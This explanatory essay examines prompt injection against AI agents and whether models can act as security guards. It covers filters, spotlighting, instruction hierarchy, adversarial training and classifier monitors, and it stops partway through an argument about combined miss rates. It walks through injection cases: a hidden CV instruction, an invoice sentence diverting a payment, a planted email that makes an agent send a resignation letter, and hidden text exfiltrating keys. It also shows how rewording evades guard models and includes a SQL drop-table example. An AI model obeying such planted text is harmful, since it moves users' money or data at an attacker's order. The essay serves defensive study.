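# Can a language model be a security component? Prompt injection, filtering and deterministic limits on output

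## How a language model reads text, and what a security component must guarantee

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and continues it, one small unit at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and companies now connect them to email, databases and payment systems so that they can carry out tasks. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, so anyone who writes part of the material can try to insert instructions of their own. Security engineers call this attack prompt injection, and they disagree about how to respond to it. Some hold that the flaw is built into the models and that no such model should guard anything. Others expect training and filters to make the attack rare enough to tolerate. A third group would leave the model as it is and use ordinary code around it to enforce the rules.

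### From tokens to actions

A model does not work on words directly. A tokenizer, a small program in front of it, cuts text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and gives each a number. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, walk through what happens next. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at each step it calculates a score z for every one of them as the possible next token. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

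p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering the temperature T raises the probability of the highest-scoring candidate. In the paper's toy example, a customer-service model has four candidates (look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, deny the request) with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. At T = 0.5 the first rises to 86.9%. A routine called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again on the longer text.

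The input to this calculation is called the context. It contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, any documents or results supplied by other software, and the tokens the model has just produced. An operation called attention lets the calculation at the last position draw on that position and every earlier one. It weights each position using the tokens, with no record of who wrote them. In a toy example where the context is "refund order please", the last position puts 44% of its weight on "order", 31% on "refund" and 25% on itself.

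Developers label each stretch of text with role tags, which mark it as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and training teaches the model to give the system's text precedence. But a tag is only a few more tokens in the same sequence, and its effect depends on training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) points out that tag and style always go together in the conversations that models learn from. Text under the user's tag looks like questions, and text under the tag for the model's reasoning sounds like analysis. The paper therefore separates the two cues by wrapping identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five tags.

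On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes part of an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as a request for action. The model generates a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, and the program parses them and runs the tool. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, a tool call that looks up an order differs by only a few tokens from one that escalates a refund dispute. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the full cycle. The agent takes in the system prompt and the user's request, fetches documents if it has a document store, may generate some reasoning, then produces a tool call and runs it. The tool's result joins the context and the cycle begins again. The paper classes the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and the tool's result as untrusted because the agent does not control its source.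 Trusted and untrusted text sit in the same context and both affect the next tool call, whereas conventional programs receive different kinds of input through separate channels.

### Prompt injection and the invoice example

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the mistake behind prompt injection. Developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in a single prompt, then treat the answer as if a firm boundary had separated the two. (SQL injection is an older attack that smuggles commands into a database through ordinary input.) In the post's example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model follows that instruction.

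This is an indirect prompt injection, because the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system and places the order in material that the model reads while working. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the order into the user's turn. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, consider the indirect kind harder to handle for agents with tools. They also argue that tools change the problem from one of content, such as a chatbot producing harmful output, to one of authorization: an agent deletes a row or transfers money on the order of somebody who had no right to give it.

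Suppose a company runs an assistant that reads invoices arriving by email and can pay them. It has one tool for reading the inbox and another that pays a given amount to a given account. An otherwise ordinary invoice for €1,840 arrives from a printing firm. One sentence in it tells the assistant to pay the money to a different account, which belongs to an attacker. The assistant cannot ignore the invoice, because it needs the amount and the due date from it and, for a new supplier, the account number too. It has to use the attacker's text for some purposes without letting it affect others.

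### The standard for a security component

The usual standard for a component that a system's security depends on is much older than language models. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer, and it had to assume that some legitimate user might be hostile and able to run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) based its solution on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to reach a program, file or device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must meet three requirements.

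- It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the check, it protects nothing.
- It must always run. Any program that can go around it becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness people can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson checked a commercial system of the day, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III, against this list. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. This violated the second requirement. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely. A reference monitor for the invoice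 assistant would stand between the assistant and the bank. Every payment would pass through it, no email could change it, and one person could read all of its code.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles for the design as a whole. The most relevant here is least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs that somebody must audit when a privilege is misused. An assistant that pays invoices, for example, should not be able to delete supplier records or forward the finance director's mail. Under a second principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses everything that no rule permits. A mistake in a rule that permits access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake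 in a rule that forbids access lets something through and may go unnoticed.

Even under least privilege, a program can be made to misuse the permissions it needs. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story in *The Confused Deputy* about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates users' code, kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write there. The directory also held the company's billing file. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

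Every part had done what its programmers intended. Hardy traces the fault to the compiler having authority from both the company and the user, with no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Security engineers have since used the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone tricks into using its power on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name one file and carry permission to write to it. The company would supply one for the statistics and the user another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

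The invoice assistant is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to make payments, but it also reads text from a stranger, and that text can influence where the money goes.

### Guard and privileged worker

Whether a language model can be a security component depends on which of two jobs it has. As a guard, it decides whether something is allowed. Guard models, a common product of this kind, score how safe a piece of text is, and other software uses the score to block or pass the text. A guard in the invoice system might check each proposed payment and return "approve" or "refuse". As a privileged worker, the model uses powers that an attacker would want, as the assistant does when it calls the payment tool, but it doesn't decide what is allowed.

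A guard has to be judged as a reference monitor, and some of the three requirements are harder for it to meet than others. Ordinary code can ensure that it always runs. Tampering is harder to rule out because the guard has to read the text it is judging, and Narisetty and colleagues note that a model screening for injections can itself be injected. The hardest requirement is that the guard be small enough to verify. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six open guard models with between one and nine billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine a model's output. Parameters are not instructions, and the code that runs a model can be short, but the behaviour that somebody would have to verify depends on the parameters.

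A worker need not meet this standard. Nobody has to prove that the invoice assistant always chooses well if something else limits what its bad choices can do. The relevant tests for a worker are whether it has only the privileges it needs (least privilege) and whether others can trick it into misusing them (the confused deputy problem). One model is often both worker and guard. For example, an assistant that judges whether an invoice is genuine and then pays it is guarding its own power to pay.

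### Repeatable answers and guarantees

People use the word "deterministic" for two different properties. One is repeatability, where the same input always gives the same output. Developers usually seek it by setting the temperature to zero. The formula above would then divide by zero, so in practice the software skips it and takes the token with the highest score.

Even setting the temperature to zero does not make a commercial service repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different versions. All had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The responses differed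 because the load on the server varied. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, that order slightly changes the sum, which is enough to change the token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

With routines that keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, these routines took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reasonably concludes that exact repeatability is an engineering problem with a workable solution, so randomness is a weak argument against language models.

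The repeatability that *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) discusses concerns one input at a time. Security also needs a guarantee that for every input x, the output f(x) stays within the permitted set. A program can be repeatable without meeting this guarantee. If a certain sentence in an invoice makes a perfectly repeatable assistant divert a payment once, the same input will make it divert the payment every time, so an attacker can rely on it.

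A model's answer to one input also does not guarantee the same answer to a slightly different one. In an example from Pinneri and Louizos, a guard model scored two polite refusals for safety, with scores below 0.5 counting as unsafe. "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." received 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." received 0.41. They then had a model reword many responses without changing the meaning. Among responses that the six guard models had confidently scored as unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one rewording that flipped the verdict to safe. Among those confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% flipped. An attacker would care about the flips from unsafe to safe, but round values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were confidently scored as unsafe. Extra training on reworded sentences lowered the average flip rates to between 7% and 25%.

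The wording of the rule can matter as much as the wording of the text being judged. In a case from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), an agent tries to collect prices from a competitor's website without checking the terms of service. Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, judged this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". The paper counts it as correct when a judge passes a borderline marketing email under a lenient policy and fails it under a strict one, but here the two phrases mean the same thing, so the verdict had no reason to change. Nobody was attacking the guard in either study, and ordinary rewording was enough to produce these effects.

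A system can offer a guarantee even if its model chooses tokens at random. If the payment software accepts only accounts on an approved list, the money can go only to those accounts, whatever temperature the assistant samples at. David C recommends "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", and "non-LLM" is the useful part of that phrase because ordinary code can be short enough for people to establish what it does with every input. Constrained decoding, which blocks every next token that would break a given grammar, also guarantees the form of an output, but the model still chooses among the permitted outputs.

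Testing alone cannot supply such a guarantee for free text. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 sequences of just 20 tokens, and an invoice is longer than that. Anderson met the same difficulty with "tiger teams", groups who tested computer systems by trying to break into them. If a team broke in, it revealed a flaw, but if it failed, the system's security remained unknown. According to Saltzer and Schroeder, this is because preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving it means showing that the designers have anticipated every possible threat. They also conceded that nobody knew how to build a large general-purpose system without flaws, and offered their principles as a way to make the flaws fewer and less serious.

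## The view that a language model cannot be a security boundary

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the security writer Bruce Schneier and the software developer Simon Willison all argue that nobody should rely on a language model to enforce a rule against an attacker. Their argument is that a prompt has no enforced separation between instructions and data, so it does not depend on how often current models fail. David C, writing for the NCSC, says that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Engineers have met this kind of problem several times before and solved it each time by adding the missing separation, but these critics think a language model has no place to add it.

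### Earlier systems that mixed commands with data

Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) starts with the American telephone network of the 1960s. Its equipment sent commands as audible tones on the same lines that carried voices. A tone of 2,600 Hz marked a long-distance line as idle, so a caller who played that tone into the phone could make calls without paying. John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box had the right pitch. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complex or try to keep them secret, but a caller could send any sound that the equipment could. Signaling System 7 fixed the problem in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel, where callers' tones could not reach them.

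Buffer overflows are the same mistake inside a computer's memory. A program reserves space for, say, a hundred characters of input, then copies in the whole input, however long it is. Longer input spills into neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the next instruction to run. An attacker who chooses the right extra characters can make the computer run part of the input as a program. David C mentions one hardware remedy, in which ARM processors tag regions of memory and check the tags.

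SQL injection is the closest relative of prompt injection, and its cure is the one that people most want to copy. Suppose the invoice system takes the supplier's name from an invoice and looks up the account in a database. A careless developer builds the query by joining pieces of text:

```
sql = "select account from suppliers where name = '" + name + "'"
```

The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. But whoever wrote the invoice can use a quotation mark too. If the "name" is `'; drop table suppliers;`, its first character ends the name early, and the database reads what follows as a second command, which deletes the table. A parameterised query avoids this:

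```
sql = "select account from suppliers where name = ?"
cursor.execute(sql, [name])
```

Here the developer writes the query before any invoice arrives. The query has one table, one comparison and one empty slot, and the name can only fill the slot. Some database software does this by quoting the value safely, and some by sending it separately. If the name is the same hostile text, the database searches for a supplier with that name and finds none. Nobody has to recognise the text as an attack, so the protection also covers attacks nobody has thought of yet.

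### Why there is no parameterised prompt

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would follow an instruction contained in a sentence it had been asked to translate into French, instead of translating it, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison named the problem prompt injection, after SQL injection, and at first hoped it could be fixed the same way. He asked for an interface that took the instruction and the data as two separate parameters (*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, 2022). A reader told him that one of OpenAI's models already had two such fields, but instructions placed in the data field still worked. By April 2023 he had concluded that parameterised prompts were "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current design of language models.

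Goodside also tried putting the untrusted sentence in quotation marks, much as a database driver does, but Brian Mastenbrook soon found a text that got past them. The program that parses a SQL query enforces the one meaning a quotation mark has there, whereas in a prompt the mark is just another token, like a role tag. CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, compares this with a story about an actor who slipped a wedding vow into a colleague's script. The colleague said the words on set, which raises the question of whether the vow is binding in real life. People can usually work out the answer from the setting, but no punctuation mark shows whether a vow is real.

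A second difference seems to me harder to engineer away. The database never needs to understand the supplier's name, but the model has to interpret the invoice to be useful. An invoice is itself a request for money, with sentences such as "please pay within 30 days to the account below", and the company wants the assistant to act on them, within limits. Separating instructions from data perfectly would therefore require determining which of a stranger's requests the company would endorse. Schneier makes a related point when he calls the influence of data on behaviour "a feature, not a bug". He goes too far in saying that models "self-modify" as they read, since a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, but the argument only requires that the text affect the output.

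David C therefore considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous as well as inexact, because developers who hear the word "injection" expect a known fix. SQL injection did have a fix, but attacks first described in the 1990s still peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults became normal. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

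### The case against relying on filters

If the prompt itself has no boundary, a company might put a filter in front of it. The simplest kind blocks known bad phrases, but David C advises against depending on this because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. The instruction need not be ordinary text either. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) mentions requests drawn in keyboard characters or shown on a billboard in a photograph. A vendor can block each trick once somebody reports it, but a new one may work until then.

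A filter that is itself a language model can catch wordings that no list contains, but an attacker can also write instructions to it. Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, describes a passage by Marco Buono that told a translating model to output "LOL" and an injection detector to report that nothing had happened. The detector reported no injection. That detector was GPT-3 with a hand-written prompt, and one trained for the job today is much harder to fool, but the attacker still writes part of its input.

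A stricter filter also blocks more legitimate text. Early web forums deleted anything that looked like HTML, the code of web pages, to prevent attacks, so their users couldn't discuss HTML. Willison points out that a translation service with an injection filter might refuse to translate his own article. The problem would be worse for the invoice assistant, because a genuine notice that a supplier has changed banks looks very much like the attack.

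Another objection is that even a 1% error rate is too high for security, because an attacker will look for the 1% and use it (Willison, 2025). In most engineering, a part that works 99% of the time can be good enough if there is a spare. The Economist applied this idea to language models in 2025, citing Victorian engineers who built everything stronger than necessary because they could not trust their iron, and Willison disagreed. Bad iron turns up in a bridge by chance, which the builder can allow for, but an attacker who has found one email that gets through can send it again to every company that uses the same assistant.

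In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes figures from one benchmark that show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. A single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.2% and 2%. If each attempt on Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time. The measured rate was lower, presumably because in some test scenarios the attack fails however often it is tried. Even so, allowing 15 attempts multiplied the success rate by about six for Sol and ten for Opus 5, and a real attacker is not limited to 15.

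Filters can still be useful. Willison objects to relying on one to make a dangerous system safe. In 2022 he accepted that a defence that works 95% of the time may be good enough for some applications, and that it hardly matters if a user types something malicious and gets a strange answer that only they see. But in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) calls 95% "very much a failing grade" for agents that can read private data and send it to strangers.

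### The "inherently confusable deputy"

David C suggests that developers think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than think of prompt injection as a kind of code injection. The word "inherently" distinguishes the model from the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file, which could be fixed. Before turning to capabilities, Hardy's colleagues let the compiler "switch hats", so that it could open one file with the company's authority and another with the user's. This solved the immediate problem, but some programs turned out to need more than two sets of authority.

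Both cures relied on the compiler being ordinary code. One part of it wrote the statistics and another wrote the debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. The invoice assistant has no such parts. The same calculation produces a payment request whether the account number came from the finance director or from a sentence in a stranger's email, so nobody can identify the step at which the model should switch from one authority to the other. Ordinary code outside the model can still keep the two authorities apart, but then that code provides the security, rather than the model.

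The NCSC therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls the text can do whatever the model's tools can do, and to ask how bad the worst case would be. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Applied strictly, the rule would severely restrict the invoice assistant. The printing firm has no right to move the company's money, so an assistant that has just read the firm's email shouldn't have that right either.

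That would remove much of the reason for having the assistant, and David C accepts this. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". He still recommends measures that lower the risk, such as marking which parts of a prompt are data. He also wants companies to log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries and the early ones may reveal the attack. He warns against any product whose seller claims that it can stop prompt injection altogether.

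In May 2026 the NCSC and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand went further. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In one scenario, which is close to the invoice case, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and an attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because they record a trusted agent's actions. The guidance also reports that organisations increasingly use agents in critical infrastructure and defence, so practice has already moved well past the advice.

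### People can be tricked too

Companies let employees make payments, and fraudsters often trick those employees. A reader called Bob raised this in a comment on Schneier's 2024 essay, asking whether anyone could trust a human assistant by that standard. Schneier replied that human and AI assistants both make mistakes, and that the interesting questions are how often they do and whether they make the same kinds of mistakes. People have had millennia to learn how human assistants go wrong.

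Schneier and Raghavan illustrate this answer with a drive-through worker. If a customer orders a cheeseburger and then demands the contents of the cash drawer, the worker will refuse. The worker knows what customers normally ask for, has been trained in procedures, and can stop and fetch the manager when something feels wrong. They call this last habit an "interruption reflex" and say that language models lack it. They admit that it can fail, as it did when a man phoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search their staff. Their claim that models fall for tricks that "wouldn't fool a third-grader" looks too broad for the best models of 2026.

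I think the point about scale will hold up longer than the rest of the reply. A fraudster has to persuade each clerk separately, and a clerk who has seen the trick can warn the others. Every copy of a model has the same parameters, so a text that works on one company's assistant has a good chance of working on another built on the same model, and it keeps working until the developer changes something. Attackers can also practise on their own accounts first. Repeated attempts are easy too. A clerk who received fifty slightly different requests to redirect the same payment would call somebody, but an assistant that handles each email separately cannot compare them.

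A human reviewer can be a weaker guard than a model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers reviewed commands from the company's coding agent. At one point the researchers replaced an approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, which is also a model, blocked 89% of the same commands.

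The testers had less to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result, but the gap is still very large. The human testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed, so having a person review what it allowed would have helped very little. In August 2026, Willison accepted that the check is better than asking people to approve everything, and also noted the 11% that it let through.

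This evidence weakens the idea that people are better judges than models, but companies do not rely on a clerk's judgement alone. They set payment limits, require a second signature above a certain sum, phone the supplier on a number they already have, and audit the books. If a clerk believes a forged invoice, these controls usually limit the damage. The clerk is trusted but is not the security boundary, and the NCSC's position is that a model should be treated the same way.

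The six agencies warn that controls designed for people do not always suit agents. Ariel Fogel, a researcher quoted in Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), gives two examples. Lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the agent already had permission for everything the attacker needed. In other cases, an agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

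### How strong the claim is

These writers can support the claim that nobody can now guarantee that a language model will keep to a rule for every text an attacker might write. That can be true even of a model that hardly ever breaks one. In June 2026 Willison (2026) described a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. Willison was surprised, and credited the labs' training with making such attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more skilled attacker might succeed.

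The same writers sometimes make stronger claims. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, said that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". He was responding to a demonstration in which hidden text in a shared document made ChatGPT search the victim's files for access keys and send them out. In their essay, Schneier and Raghavan call prompt injection "an unsolvable problem", but a few lines later they say they don't know whether an immune model is possible. In July 2026 Schneier wrote that prevention is impossible "in the general case" but that blocking attacks in specific cases is getting much better.

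A reader objected that the paper behind Schneier's claim of impossibility concerned jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its rules, and that a different design might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. David C says, more cautiously, that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. The argument from history is also inconclusive, because the telephone network could not be secured until AT&T redesigned it. Schneier wrote in 2024 that some researcher will one day work out how to separate the data and control paths.

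## The view that training and layered filters can make models secure enough

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are selling agents without waiting for such a redesign. All three accept that attackers will sometimes get their models to follow malicious instructions, but they don't think this rules out using the models. Spam filters, fraud detection and malware scanners all miss some of what they are meant to catch, yet few companies would run a mail server or a bank without them. On this view, security means keeping the expected damage low enough for the job, and a model that very rarely obeys an attacker is good enough for many jobs.

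Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) make Google DeepMind's case for this view in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. They agree with the critics that security should be judged by the worst an adversary can do. But formal worst-case guarantees exist only for small models in toy settings, so a defence for a large model can only make attacks harder and more expensive. Developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 cost them less than $10, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

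OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-support employee who can give out refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the employee and get away with it, so the company caps refunds with ordinary code. Developers also train the model to resist manipulation, as a company would train the employee, and add filters to detect attacks, as colleagues would watch for fraud. Their methods for both have changed a great deal since 2024.

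### Marking untrusted text

The simplest method changes only the prompt. The Microsoft paper *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to show a model which text came from outside. In one, delimiting, the developer puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text and tells the model to obey nothing in between. Hines and colleagues advise against it because an attacker who learns the symbols can type the closing one.

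Datamarking spreads a marker through the whole text, so a line of an invoice becomes "please^pay^within^30^days". An attacker could avoid the marks by writing without spaces, so the paper recommends a random marker at random positions. The chance of guessing a marker of k characters from a set of N is 1/N^k, or about one in 34 million for five characters from a set of 32. But an attacker may not need to forge the marker, because the model can still read a marked hostile sentence and may obey it.

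The third way, encoding, converts the text to a format such as base64, which capable models can read directly. ROT13, which swaps each letter for the one 13 places along, is a poor choice because applying it twice restores the original text. An attacker can send an instruction already in ROT13, and the defence will turn it into plain English.

In Microsoft's tests, datamarking and encoding, two forms of spotlighting, cut the success rate of a simple attack from about half to a few per cent or less. Microsoft's researchers acknowledge that nobody clearly understands why. They compare the method to moving a telephone network's control tones to frequencies that voices rarely reach, which stopped accidental interference but not deliberate fraud. A year later, Shi and colleagues found that spotlighting helped only marginally on Gemini 2.0, and by then Gemini's developers were putting most of their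 effort into training.

### Training a model to rank its instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt above the user and the user above the results of tools. OpenAI later added a rank for the developer, between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the rule in exact form. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that the i-th source would accept, starting from the top. Then

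Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

A lower source can narrow the choice that higher ones have left open, but if it contradicts them the model ignores it.

Suppose the developer of the invoice assistant forbids payments above €5,000 and the user asks it to pay the printing firm. A planted order to pay €50,000 falls outside what those instructions allow, so the model should ignore it. But neither the developer nor the user named an account, so a planted order to send the €1,840 to a different account contradicts neither of them, and under the rule as written the model should follow it. A model could therefore learn the hierarchy perfectly and still pay the attacker, unless someone higher in the hierarchy had said which accounts are acceptable.

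Training a model to put higher-ranked instructions first is difficult, because it can learn shortcuts such as refusing whenever a password comes up. Guo and colleagues use easy tasks, such as answering in a given format or keeping a PIN secret, so that a failure almost always means the model ranked its instructions wrongly. A short Python program marks each answer. A second model, with no safety training, writes a conflicting lower-ranked message, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, and uses the result to revise the message. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the higher-ranked instruction. Other tasks penalise needless refusals, for example when the prompt says that the password is "harmony" and is not confidential.

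This made GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, more resistant on most of the tests but modestly worse in ordinary use. Its win rate in chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) makes training examples even simpler to produce. Its method pairs two text-processing instructions and uses Python programs to carry out both, which gives one right and one wrong answer without a model writing either.

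Other researchers tried to train the separation between prompt and data that Willison had asked for in 2022. In *StruQ* (2024), a program in front of the model puts the developer's prompt and the data into separate parts of a fixed format, and training teaches the model to answer queries in that format. *SecAlign* (2024) added examples of what to avoid. For each prompt x that contains an injection, the model sees a good answer y_w, which responds to the real instruction, and a bad answer y_l, which responds to the injected one. Training then lowers the quantity

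L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. L falls when the good answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the bad one becomes less likely.

Its successor, *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), targets agents and makes its training examples with little effort. It takes two unrelated tasks from an ordinary training set and inserts the second at a random place in the data of the first. Before this training, the model answers each task separately, and the two answers serve as y_w and y_l respectively. Because both are in the model's own style, training changes little besides which instruction the model follows. The trained model needs no more compute to run than the original.

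The injected text in these examples always introduces a different task, so the examples don't cover attacks such as a wrong account number in an invoice, which changes a detail of the task the user requested. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed research up to October 2025, found the same gap in most defences and benchmarks, which overlook tasks where the agent has to act on what it reads. They also found that many defences look effective because they stop the agent from using what it reads. For example, an assistant that ignored everything in an invoice would resist every injection but couldn't pay the invoice.

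### Training on attacks

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by using ones that have already worked on it. Shi and colleagues describe how Google did this for Gemini 2.5. The team first generated many realistic conversations with different tools and private data, then used automated attackers to produce thousands of hostile texts that made the model misbehave in them. It ran the same cases again with a strong warning at the end of the prompt and kept the answers that did what the user had asked. It then trained the model on those answers without the warning. To test whether the resistance extended to unfamiliar attacks, the team trained the model on attacks that misuse email and held back those that misuse the calendar. Resistance improved on both, though one kind of attack still nearly always worked on the calendar.

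OpenAI turned this into a continuous process for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to attack the agent. The attacking model tests each draft attack in a simulator and can see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. In one case it planted an email that told the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the chief executive. OpenAI trains the next version of the agent on successful attacks, and hopes to find them before criminals do. Anthropic also rewards its models in training for refusing orders hidden in simulated web pages, and employs people to look for new attacks because people are still more inventive than automated systems.

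### Anthropic's two checks

The 2022 detector, which Buono's text fooled, read the same text as the model it protected. Current products arrange their checks differently. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, for example, describes one check on the data entering its coding agent and another on the agent's actions.

The incoming check, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans each web page, file or other tool result before the agent reads it. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe leaves it in place but adds a warning to be suspicious and keep to the user's request.

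The outgoing check is a classifier, also a Claude model, which can block a tool call before it runs. Simple reads and edits within the project skip it. For other calls, a first stage outputs a single yes-or-no token and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the call, a second stage reasons about it at length. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of missed attempts to send private data out from 1.8% to 5.7%, in a test of 1,000 artificial attempts. After three blocked calls in a row or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

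The most important design choice is to give the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but to withhold the tool results and the agent's explanations. This prevents a hostile web page from passing instructions directly to the classifier, and a hijacked agent from swaying it with a false explanation. If a file contains an instruction to post the company's access keys to some website, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it does receive the agent's attempt to post the keys, which the user never asked for. Shi and colleagues had tested an early form of this idea, in which a separate model judged the agent's response against the user's request with the untrusted data removed.

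### Multiplying the miss rates

Two imperfect checks can together stop nearly all attacks. If the incoming check misses 4% of attacks, the outgoing check misses 2%, and the misses are independent, then only 0.08% of attacks (0.04 × 0.02 = 0.0008), or one in 1,250, get past both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model, uses this kind of reasoning when it claims that the two layers "fail independently".

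The multiplication is only valid if attacks that get past the first check are no harder than average for the second. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

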